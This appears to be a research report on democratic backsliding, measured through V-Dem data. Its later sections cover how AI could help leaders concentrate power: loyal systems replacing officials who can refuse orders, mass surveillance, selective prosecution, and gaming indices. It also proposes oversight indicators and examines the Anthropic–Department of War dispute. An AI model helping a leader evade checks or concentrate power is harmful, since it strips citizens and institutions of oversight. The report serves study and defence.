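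The finding on courts is the most interesting one for executive aggrandizement, because courts matter both before and after a decline begins. Strong courts have a fairly weak link with avoiding a decline, since even democracies with moderately strong courts usually avoid one. The difference between democracies with stronger and weaker courts is much larger once a decline has begun.

Strong courts may stop leaders from fully dismantling democracy, or courts may still look strong in some countries because the leader has not yet targeted them. In the second case, their strength mostly shows how far the process has gone. Boese and colleagues reduce this problem by using each country's ratings from the year before and controlling for how long the episode has lasted, but they can't remove it, and they make no firm causal claims.

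Hungary shows why it is risky to rely on courts alone to protect democracy. It was classified as a liberal democracy in 2009, which requires high scores for courts and civil liberties, but Orbán could still change the Constitutional Court because he had the votes to rewrite its rules. Courts probably protect democracy better when changing them requires a larger majority.

Boese and colleagues find no clear link between legislative constraints and whether democracies survive, whereas Sato and colleagues find that an early loss of legislative oversight is typical of democracies that break down. Both results could be true, because the first concerns how strong the legislature is and the second concerns when it weakens relative to other institutions. The two teams share two members and use the same V-Dem ratings, so any agreement between their findings is not independent confirmation.

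Anna Lührmann, whose work Sato and colleagues cite, describes a sequence that begins before the erosion, when discontent with established parties brings to power a party that rejects pluralism. The party then dismantles institutions. Hungary and Turkey fit this account well. Such a party's victory would be an unusually early sign, available on election night. The reliability of this sign depends on how many such parties have governed without doing lasting damage, which the sequence doesn't show.

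### How many democracies survive, and how long they have

Few democracies have survived a decline large enough for V-Dem to count, but the share that did depends heavily on which cases researchers include.

| Study | Declines that began in democracies | Democracies that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 completed by 2019 | 19 (23%) |
| Sato and colleagues | 69 completed by 2021 | 7 (10%) |
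| Nord and colleagues | 28 still under way in 2025 | 13 so far (46%) |

The first two studies use different versions of the same dataset. The later version has fewer completed episodes even though it covers two more years. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 2022, and the count fell again, to 63. A few changes in how V-Dem dates or classifies old cases can therefore halve the survival rate.

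The 46% looks more hopeful mainly because many of those declines are recent. Nord and colleagues first identified eight of the 13 surviving cases in the latest report or the one before. All three figures also leave out small declines that stopped early.

Nord and colleagues list five countries that are recovering from a democratic decline that stopped short of breakdown. In four of them, Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala and Poland, recovery began when voters removed the people in power. If elections are usually the last check to weaken, voters may still be able to do this several years into a decline.

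No study here directly measures the time between a democracy's first decline and its breakdown. The nearest figure comes from Boese and colleagues, whose 96 episodes included a total of 516 years in which the country was still a democracy, or about 5.4 years per episode. This average includes democracies that survived and 12 episodes that were still under way. It also includes coups, which can end a democracy almost at once, so gradual aggrandizement probably takes longer on average.

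Individual cases vary a great deal.

| Country | First year of decline | Autocracy or breakdown | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Turkey | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Serbia | 2010 | 2014 | 4 |
| Mexico | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| Zambia | 2011 | 2013 | 2 |
| Benin | 2018 | 2019 | 1 |

V-Dem's dating rule might leave little time between a warning and the failure of democracy. If the rule identifies a decline two years after it starts, and V-Dem publishes the result the following March, about three years will have passed. Of the countries in the table, Hungary would then have had five years left and Serbia about one. In Zambia and Benin, the warning would have come after democracy had failed. The table includes only democracies that failed, so it cannot show how long a typical decline lasts.

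A fast decline becomes visible sooner. The United States qualified after two years because the second year's fall was so large. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of that size took eight years in Serbia and about a decade in India and Turkey.

### Sorting the signs

The signs differ in how much time they leave for a response.

| When it appears | Signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before erosion | Weak courts, short democratic experience, low income, an earlier decline | Correlations across countries |
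| Before erosion | A governing party that rejects pluralism; a majority large enough to change the constitution | Case histories |
| First steps | New rules for choosing judges or limiting what they can review; dismissal of watchdogs; a legislature that stops questioning the executive | Hungarian and US timelines; order of decline across countries |
| First steps, especially in older democracies | Pressure on broadcasters, universities and civic groups | Order of decline across countries |
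| Confirmation | Unfair elections; a total fall of 0.10 on V-Dem's index; a lower regime class | Follows from the order of decline or from V-Dem's definitions |

The conditions in the first row change slowly, so they can help someone choose which countries to study but not when to act. A constitution-changing majority is a more specific sign, and it was visible in Hungary on election night in April 2010. But such a majority, which Magyar also has now, shows only that a leader has the means to expand executive power.

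The first steps are probably the most useful warning signs because they are public, have exact dates and come while courts and voters can still respond. They are also the most likely to cause false alarms, since healthy democracies change their courts and dismiss officials too.

None of the studies of what precedes a decline or what weakens first has tested its findings as forecasts. Boese and colleagues report correlations in past data, while Sato and colleagues describe the order of events in countries that had already declined. V-Dem's forecasting models use ratings of courts and legislatures alongside hundreds of other variables, so their tests cannot show whether a fall in legislative oversight is a good warning by itself.

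Since 1993, according to Boese and colleagues, about 3% of the democracies that were not already in decline have entered one each year. If democracies showing a particular sign faced triple that risk, which would be a strong result, their chance of decline would be 9%, and ten out of eleven warnings would still be wrong about the following year. Over five years their risk would be about 38%, compared with 14% for a typical democracy. To test whether any of the first steps predicts decline this well, researchers could take V-Dem's older editions as originally published, flag every democracy in which legislative oversight fell by half a point, and count how many went on to decline.

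## How AI could change executive aggrandizement and what existing indices would miss

The warning signs in Hungary and the United States were visible largely because leaders had to overcome people who could obstruct them. When a government has to dismiss an inspector general or force judges into early retirement, it leaves a dated public record. AI could give a leader the same obedience without a confrontation, and courts, legislatures and elections might then look much the same while constraining the leader less. V-Dem's questions would capture some of this, but mostly late. It is unclear how likely any of this is. In the known cases from 2025, AI played at most a supporting role, and most of the damage came from ordinary dismissals and executive orders.

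### Why leaders have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, because a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Most of the paper is about outright coups, including coups with autonomous weapons, but it applies the same argument to gradual backsliding.

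Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. The danger is in cases the rules leave open. Suppose a ministry's AI system must obey both the law and the president. A court orders the ministry to pay a grant, but the president claims the ruling doesn't apply and tells the system to withhold the money. A human official could ask a lawyer, stall or resign, but the system would follow whatever priority its designers had given it, in every office at once.

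Forethought and Rozenshtein (2025) disagree about how capable the AI would have to be. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and public administration, far beyond what existed in April 2025. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks the tools of 2025, or of the next few years, are enough to concentrate power in the presidency (*The Unitary Artificial Executive*).

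They are partly talking about different jobs, since replacing a civil service takes much more than helping a small loyal staff search records. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. If the same holds in government, software should be able to match names against databases well before it can run a ministry.

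### Automated administration

Rozenshtein says the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern because no president can supervise millions of employees. He expects AI to act as the president's proxy throughout the executive branch, building presidential preferences into individual decisions. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, similarly wrote shortly before joining the White House that full presidential control of the executive branch might become more possible by the end of Trump's term than anyone had imagined (quoted in Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

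Much of what outsiders know about a government comes from internal conflict, such as resignations, leaks and lawsuits by dismissed staff. Replacing officials with AI would probably cause one burst of conflict, when people lost their jobs, and then very little. A country's score might fall that year and then level off, and readers could mistake the lack of conflict for stability. Under Maerz and colleagues' rule, the episode of autocratization would formally end after five years of level scores. If the government left posts empty as people retired, even the first burst of conflict might not happen.

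Forethought is especially worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) includes one question on whether the election body can apply the law impartially and free from government control, and another on whether it has enough staff and resources to run an election well.

A president's office could supply the electoral commission with software that decides which voter registrations need more documents. The commission would keep its members and its legal independence. V-Dem's experts would lower the commission's autonomy score only if they learned who controlled the software's instructions, but they might raise its capacity score straight away because the registration backlog had gone. Both scores feed into V-Dem's measure of clean elections, so the country's democracy score could improve at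 first.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI would give leaders such smooth control. Much of an official's work is weighing conflicting goals, and there is no agreed way to optimise that. Subordinates also learn to manipulate whatever their superiors use to monitor them. When Beijing judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials distorted the growth figures. Officials could likewise tailor the documents that an AI system reads, so leaders who relied on the system might hear bad news later than everyone else.

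These are good reasons to expect an automated state to be badly run, but weaker reasons to expect it to be harmless. A government can cut off grants to a university that criticizes it without understanding much about universities.

### Surveillance and selective enforcement

Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully against chosen opponents. Rozenshtein is more concerned about enforcement against everyone, such as a system that flags every visa overstay in the country. Such a system could also help a leader target opponents, because a government that can detect every violation can choose which ones to pursue.

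Suppose the opposition and the governing party have 1,000 donors each, and 10% of each group have made a minor tax error. If the tax office has enough staff to audit 20 donors from each group, it finds about two errors on each side. If software checks everyone, it finds 100 on each side, and the office can then prosecute 80 opposition donors and five of the governing party's. A fair judge would convict in each of the 85 cases. The abuse is visible only to someone who can compare those cases with the 115 donors who made similar errors and were not prosecuted.

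US courts would have trouble making that comparison. As Rozenshtein notes, the Supreme Court presumes that judges cannot review decisions not to enforce a law, because agencies must ration scarce resources. AI could end that scarcity, but the precedent could remain. Judges could remain fully independent, and V-Dem's score for judicial constraints could stay high, while the government's friends escaped prosecution.

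AI also reduces the number of people who know what is going on. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video analysis programme, can do work that once took 2,000. If each person had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 100% with a team of 2,000 but only 18% with a team of 20. A leader could also find 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000.

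The Digital Society Project, which collects yearly ratings of online politics from V-Dem's network of experts, comes closest to measuring this. None of its questions, listed in *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), mentions AI. Experts rate how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media, from hardly at all to virtually everything, but they are not asked about cameras, bank records or phone locations. The scale also doesn't clearly distinguish a government that collects every post and reads a few from one that uses software to analyse them all.

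Experts also rate how likely the authorities are to arrest someone who posts political content against the government. The question is about what would happen to a person who did post, so the score should not improve just because frightened people have stopped posting. But a tax prosecution of the same critic would not count.

AI surveillance has more evidence of dissent to learn from in a democracy than in an autocracy. Farrell and Shalizi cite an argument that autocracies struggle to predict dissent because repression stops people from showing the behaviour a model would have to learn from. In a democracy that is starting to decline, opponents still sign petitions, give money to parties and post under their own names, so the data are probably best when a leader first begins to weaken checks on executive power.

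### Legal and political strategy

Forethought suggests that a leader with sole access to a large, highly skilled AI workforce could use it to win elections, exploit legal loopholes and dismantle checks while keeping plausible deniability. Orbán's government did the legal work with human lawyers. Rohlfing and Wind point out that lawful steps do their damage in combination. AI might make harmful combinations easier to find, since finding one among thousands of statutes is partly a search problem.

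AI could help an executive find ways to expand power in smaller steps. If a country lost 0.009 a year on the Electoral Democracy Index for a decade, it would stay below Maerz and colleagues' threshold, and the decline would never count as an autocratization episode. V-Dem publishes its questions, so a strategist could also look for steps that none of them covers. There is no sign that any government has tried this.

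A leader may not need new laws to gain power. V-Dem gives a legislature the top score for its role in lawmaking if every law of any consequence has its approval. If a president relies on powers in an old statute instead of passing a new law, that score may not change. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States, and Trump based many of his tariffs on emergency powers. The Supreme Court later ruled against those tariffs, which importers had seen on every invoice. An obscure change in how an agency interprets its own rules would be easier to miss.

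The same problem affects the measurement of propaganda. The Digital Society Project's scale for government falsehoods on social media depends largely on how many key political issues the government lies about. A thousandfold increase in personalised messages about the same issues could leave the score unchanged, and persuasive but accurate messages would not count.

Political strategy is among the most open-ended kinds of work, so it may be the last of these tasks that AI does well. Advice also has limits, since even a clever plan to amend the constitution won't help a leader who lacks the votes in parliament.

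### Unequal access to the best systems

A legislature can check the executive only if it can work out what the executive is doing. Forethought expects access to the strongest AI to narrow, because development costs are rising and companies will hold back the most dangerous capabilities. Heads of state could still demand access on national security grounds. A parliamentary committee with weaker tools would then find less, even though it kept its full legal power to investigate.

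Secrecy would make this worse. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for an AI system whose decisions nobody can fully explain, used inside a security programme that outsiders are not allowed to see. Congress depends on the executive for the information it would need to examine either the system or the programme.

V-Dem has a yes-or-no question on whether each member of the lower chamber has at least one staff member with policy expertise. If AI gave an agency with 50 analysts the equivalent of 50,000, the answer for the legislators overseeing it would still be yes. Ratings of how often the legislature questions and investigates the executive might also not fall as long as the hearings continued.

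Two of the Digital Society Project's questions allow a comparison between the government and the major political parties. Experts judge separately whether each has the skilled staff and resources to protect itself against cyber attacks. A widening gap would be a useful sign, but only for cyber defense. The answer options for the question about parties refer to "the government", apparently because of an editing error, which could confuse the experts.

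Access to AI may not become so unequal, since Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Journalists, opposition parties and judges could then use AI too, and if they could get the tax office's records, they could make the comparison that exposes selective prosecution.

### Which V-Dem questions would move

| What experts rate | Likely effect of AI | What the score would miss | When it would change |
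|---|---|---|---|
| Election body's autonomy | Falls if experts learn that the executive controls its software | Unpublished instructions | After a leak or a disputed election |
| Election body's staff and resources | May improve | Who directs the new capacity | First scores after adoption |
| Legislature's approval of laws | Little or none | Rule through existing laws | Possibly never |
| Legislators' expert staff | None | The executive's growing advantage | Possibly never |
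| Range of people consulted on policy | Falls if the leader openly stops consulting others | Consultation for show | First scores after an open change |
| Monitoring of social media | Worsens | Cameras, bank records, phone locations | Once experts hear of it |
| Arrests for political posts | Worsens if arrests follow | Audits, fines and lost licences | After the first known cases |
| Government falsehoods online | Worsens if they spread to new issues | Volume and personal targeting | Once experts recognise the source |

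Of the eight ratings, the Liberal Democracy Index uses only the two that cover the election body. Someone who followed only the index would miss even the changes that experts noticed in the other six.

A change that experts notice at once still takes time to show up in full, because V-Dem averages these scores over the days of the year. Suppose experts agree that social media monitoring worsened from 3 to 1 on 1 October 2027. V-Dem would publish a 2027 average of about 2.5 around March 2028. The full fall to 1 would appear only in March 2029, 17 months after it happened.

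If experts learned of the change only from a leak in 2030, they might reasonably lower their scores for 2027, which would worsen the hindsight problem in backtests.

### Few or no past cases to learn from

V-Dem's forecasting models are trained on data that begin in 1970, and for almost all of that period no government had AI that could do an official's job. A modeller could add a variable for such AI, but it would be zero nearly everywhere, so a regression or decision tree could learn almost nothing from it. A modeller who leaves it out is assuming that the relationships in the older data still hold.

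AI could make some existing indicators misleading. Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were more likely to avoid a decline. Forethought compares AI to oil, which can make a government less accountable because the government no longer depends on taxing its citizens. If a few AI companies supplied much of a country's revenue, a model trained on past data might lower its risk estimate because income was rising, even as the risk increased.

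Leaders in Turkey and Hungary replaced judges and officials with loyalists, and those cases show what can happen once the people in important posts stop resisting. But they offer little evidence of how much faster or more quietly AI could bring that about.

New evidence will also come slowly. Suppose that 20 democracies automate much of their administration and this doubles their yearly risk of entering a decline from the usual 3% to 6%. Over five years, the expected number of declines would rise from three to six. But even if AI had no effect, there would be about an 8% chance of six or more declines, and if it did double the risk, there would be a 44% chance of fewer than six. Leaders who already planned to weaken checks on their power might also be the most eager to automate, so a higher rate would not prove that AI was the cause.

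### Known uses in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent US case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025. Farrell and Shalizi report that DOGE applied language models and AI agents to many open-ended tasks, often very badly. They see several overlapping causes for the cuts to the federal bureaucracy, so the case is good evidence that a government used AI while weakening its civil service, but not that the weakening depended on AI.

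Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Musk's team was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI in personnel decisions with DOGE. Public evidence is limited, but if the report was right, these searches are close to the kind of loyalty monitoring that would discourage officials from objecting.

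Better evidence exists about the campaign against foreign students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism, and it suggests that the campaign relied on human labour. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts. But at a trial that July, a Homeland Security official testified that a team of analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from the private website Canary Mission.

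The legal record is clearer in Hungary, where parliament in March 2025 allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings. The law was aimed at Budapest's Pride march, and the government plainly meant to use AI against the freedom of assembly, but a record crowd still marched in June. The police then said they would not fine those who took part.

Other examples show adoption or ambition more than harm. Rozenshtein reports that the US government's uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year. Farrell and Shalizi mention a senior Pentagon official who wants employees to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Such checks could sensibly aid planning or enforce conformity, depending on who writes the strategy and what happens to people who fail them. Rozenshtein also reports that, according to leaked documents, the Chinese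 company GoLaxy built a system that writes personalised propaganda, which the Chinese government used in Hong Kong and against Taiwan. A company's own documents are weak evidence that its product worked, and China already had few checks on executive power for such a system to weaken.

None of these cases shows that a court or legislature lost power because of AI. Secret uses of AI, which matter most here, would be least likely to appear in the public record.

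### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Trump didn't need AI to expand his power in 2025, and existing measures clearly showed the US decline. A leader with a compliant legislature has little reason to wait for better AI. For the next few years, tracking what leaders do to courts and watchdogs may therefore be more useful than tracking which AI systems they buy.

Kapoor and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical work the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Neither argument is specifically about backsliding, but both apply to it fairly well, because a government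 that wants to automate its ministries has to connect old databases, rewrite procedures and survive lawsuits.

A leader who is dismantling checks is removing some of the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues list, such as regulation, professional norms and political pushback. DOGE used its tools before they worked well. An ordinary agency would regard software that wrongly cancels grants as a failure, but a leader who mainly wants to frighten critics might find it good enough.

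Belief in AI can also do damage before the technology is ready. *AI as Social Technology* reports that one of its authors asked someone close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI as capable as people would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. Existing indicators can detect this kind of harm quite easily, since mass firings are public.

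Bad automation produces wrongful decisions, lawsuits and angry officials, all of which come to the attention of the press and the experts who rate the country. A system that carried out the same orders competently would produce far fewer of them, so the indices are likely to miss more aggrandizement as the technology improves.

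## Which indicators could reveal AI-enabled backsliding in time

AI-enabled backsliding is democratic backsliding in which AI systems supply the labour, surveillance, strategy or force that a leader needs. Competent systems may cause few scandals, so an early warning can't rely on the press. The most promising signs are probably refusals to disclose, such as an agency denying auditors access to its AI logs, because outsiders can notice a refusal without knowing what is being withheld. But nobody appears to have tested whether any of these signs predict backsliding. The best-documented case so far is a 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, and it is still unclear whether the early signs in that case were a false alarm.

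### Five tests for an indicator

A useful indicator should meet five conditions:

- People outside the executive can observe it.
- It changes early enough for courts, legislators or voters to respond.
- It separates abuse from ordinary modernisation.
- The government can't easily manipulate it.
- Somebody has the power to act on it.

Separating abuse from modernisation is the hardest of these problems, because a tax office that wants to catch more fraud may buy the same software as one that wants to pursue the opposition's donors. Manipulation is also a bigger problem for these indicators than for V-Dem's ratings, since government agencies supply most of the data on how they use AI.

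### Seven candidates

Most of the candidate indicators come from Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposed safeguards. Treating a missing safeguard as a warning sign is a small inference, because Forethought did not propose the safeguards as indicators. Two candidates go well beyond what Forethought wrote, and the table labels them as inferences. One of the two also draws on the AI Power Disparity Index, a 2025 proposal to measure how much power AI gives governments, technology companies and other groups over one another.

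| Candidate | Where it comes from | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in policing, intelligence and the military | Official inventories of government AI | Yearly lists from civilian agencies |
| Removal of human posts with the power to refuse | Inference from Forethought's point about officials who refuse orders | None |
| Terms of government AI contracts | Forethought's proposed tracker of procurement decisions | Scattered memos and court records |
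| Auditors' access to AI logs | Forethought's proposals on logging and audits | No regular data |
| Gap in AI access between the executive and the legislature or courts | Inference from Forethought and the AI Power Disparity Index | None |
| AI surveillance of critics | Forethought's concern about prosecution of political enemies | Yearly expert ratings, for social media only |
| Secrecy about government AI and its rules | Forethought's proposed tracker of directives and reclassification decisions | Late, missing or incomplete publications |

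The next table applies the five tests. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of them.

| Candidate | Visible from outside | Early | Separates abuse | Hard to game | Someone can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in policing, intelligence and the military | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Posts with the power to refuse | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
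| Contract terms | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Auditors' access to logs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Gap in AI access | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Surveillance of critics | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Surveillance of critics is the only candidate indicator that clearly distinguishes abuse from modernisation, but outsiders tend to learn of it through leaks and trials, after it has begun. The candidate indicators that appear early are all more ambiguous.

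### Why counting AI systems isn't enough

The US government's yearly inventory of its AI uses offers the most data of any candidate indicator, but it is also one of the weakest. Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies listed 445 "high-impact" uses for 2025, but 215 of them, including software that summarises clinical data, belonged to Veterans Affairs. A rise in the total could easily reflect more AI use in hospitals rather than backsliding.

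Counting only law-enforcement uses of AI gives a better indicator than counting all government uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds 86 law-enforcement uses at the Department of Homeland Security and 170 at the Department of Justice. At the FBI, such uses rose from 15 to 27 in a year, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The increase may reflect expanding surveillance, or the FBI may be buying the same tools as other organizations.

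Trends are also hard to read. Brookings notes that 21 agencies reported in 2023 and 41 in 2025, so some of the growth in the total comes from more agencies reporting. The trade news site FedScoop reports that the categories changed between 2024 and 2025 and agencies left the category blank for many entries.

Agencies also have several ways to avoid scrutiny of a system. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial rebuild of the inventory data, found 110 systems labeled "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", about one for every four that agencies accepted as high-impact. Many of these exemptions may be correct, but the label doesn't show which. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the White House budget office's instructions for the inventory, lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, without an entry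 for each use. The Justice Department says it withheld some information.

The largest gap in the inventories is military use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes that the Department of Defense is exempt from some of the inventory requirements. The public therefore can't look up how the government uses AI to select targets, although it can look up civilian uses such as summarising medical notes.

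### Logs and secrecy

Forethought wants the government to log its use of AI comprehensively, treat the logs as federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. It also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. AI could in principle make government easier to audit, because AI systems can record every instruction they receive, which human officials usually don't do.

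August guidance from the National Archives lets agencies decide case by case what to preserve from their use of AI, according to *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the retention rules don't apply to AI that officials use for "personal convenience". This exemption is sensible when an official asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. But if an official asks for a list of grant holders who have criticised the president and treats the request as a convenience, an auditor may later find no record of it. AI companies often can't supply the missing record, because their government contracts forbid them from keeping data.

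Auditors' access to the logs is a fairly good indicator because auditors can publicly report an agency's refusal. But intelligence agencies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, and any agency can hand over an incomplete log.

Secrecy is ambiguous in the same way. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of a new process for governing advanced AI remain confidential. Some of this secrecy may protect real security interests. It is more informative to compare what a government publishes with what its own rules require. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the Trump administration's own minimal standards. Modernisation doesn't explain a failure like this,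 though poor record-keeping might.

### Posts that can refuse, and unequal access

AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation, so an obvious indicator is how many people can still refuse. Forethought points to South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An outside group could list the positions whose approval is required before the government uses force, opens an investigation or cuts off a grant, and record when software takes over the approval.

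A government could evade this count by keeping a person in the post who approves everything. The rate of refusals would be harder to fake. If a reviewer who used to reject 20 of 500 cases a month now approves all 5,000 that an AI system prepares, the post no longer acts as a check. Nobody seems to collect either number.

The AI Power Disparity Index might eventually help measure unequal access. It treats power as a relation between two parties. It would record one party's resources, how that party can use them, which of the other party's actions it can affect, how much it changes the probability of those actions, and what each side gives up in the attempt.

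Suppose a president's office has far better AI than a congressional committee. This AI is the office's resource, and its means of influence is answering the committee's requests with more material than the committee can analyse. The action affected is the committee's opening of an investigation. If the chance that the committee investigates a questionable programme drops from 60% to 20%, the degree of influence is 40 percentage points. Counting the AI subscriptions in each branch would not measure this effect.

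The index is so far a framework without scores. Its designers suggest that experts settle the details over several rounds of anonymous surveys. They start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The index would therefore not register a president gaining power over Congress unless the experts split government into its branches. The designers accept that their groups are not uniform, so this change would be easy to make at the start.

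### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms always barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other limits but kept those two.

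The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based mostly on undisputed facts.

| Date | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Department asks Anthropic to drop its limits | The two parties |
| 4 December 2025 | Emails over contract terms begin | The two parties |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts | Everyone |
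| January–February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for limits in an essay and an interview; newspapers report the dispute | Everyone |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February | People at a private meeting |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses | Everyone |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from dealing with the company | Everyone |
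| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Anthropic and committees of Congress, by letter |

Anyone tracking contract terms would have seen a clear public sign on 9 January, seven weeks before the ban. The Department of War (2026) memo gave officials 180 days to add the new language to every AI contract, and created a monthly board with the power to waive requirements not in statute. A careful reader could have predicted that officials would soon demand that any supplier with its own limits drop them. But nothing in the memo suggested that the government would punish a supplier that refused.

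Anthropic knew months earlier than the public. Congress had almost no notice because Hegseth wrote to the committees only as he made the designation. The law lets him use this power only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but his letters did not describe which ones he had considered. Anthropic saw the department's internal reasoning only after suing.

Whether the January sign was a true warning or a false alarm depends on what it was supposed to warn of. If that was unlawful punishment of a critic, it was a true warning under the California court's ruling. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he designated it a risk. On 4 March, after the designation, his under secretary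 was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

But on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

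On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. A forecaster scoring the January sign today would have one court ruling on each side.

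The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, makes the best case that this is a false alarm. It argues that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, unlike companies, answer to the public. This is a good defence of the demand for broader terms. A government that asks for "any lawful use" is asking to operate within the limits that Congress and the courts have set, and it is odd to rely on a company's usage policy to check the executive.

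It is a weaker defence of the punishment. The department could have cancelled the contract and bought from one of the other suppliers that Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Instead, Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups had argued that contract terms are a relatively durable safeguard because a government can't rewrite them alone. The dispute exposed a weakness in that argument, since a government can make it very expensive for a company to refuse new terms.

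If the event being forecast is AI-enabled backsliding itself, nobody outside the government can score the indicator. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and has no technical way to enforce its terms. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. So the public record doesn't show whether the department wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or only objected to a company setting the rules. An auditor with access to the scores could start to answer that question.

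In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power in future. They may be right, but we can't tell from one case how often such disputes lead to anything worse. Anthropic and Rosen, an Oxford researcher, both describe the designation as unprecedented for an American company, so there is no base rate to use.

The most telling event in the case was a familiar one, a government punishing a company that had criticised it. The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter Scoring Rubric* has no question about AI, but it gives up to four points for a private sector free of undue political pressure, so a careful scorer could record the Anthropic dispute there without a new indicator. But the score would come out once a year, and the dispute went from public memo to government-wide ban in 49 days.

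### Two indicators as forecast questions

Secrecy and auditors' access did best on the five tests, and both can be turned into forecasting questions with a set date and an answer the public can check. The rules below are meant to avoid the vague wording and reliance on non-public information that spoiled some questions in the Democracy Threat Index.

| | Access to logs | Publication of inventories |
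|---|---|---|
| Question | Will GAO report in 2027 that a federal agency withheld AI logs it had requested? | Will Homeland Security or the Justice Department fail to publish an AI inventory for 2026 by 30 June 2027? |
| Yes | A GAO report, letter or testimony dated in 2027 names an agency that had not supplied the logs when GAO finished its work | At the end of 30 June, at least one department has no public list of its individual AI uses, on its own website or OMB's |
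| No | GAO publishes at least one audit in 2027 for which it says it requested logs, and reports no such case | Both lists are public by the deadline, even if they are incomplete |
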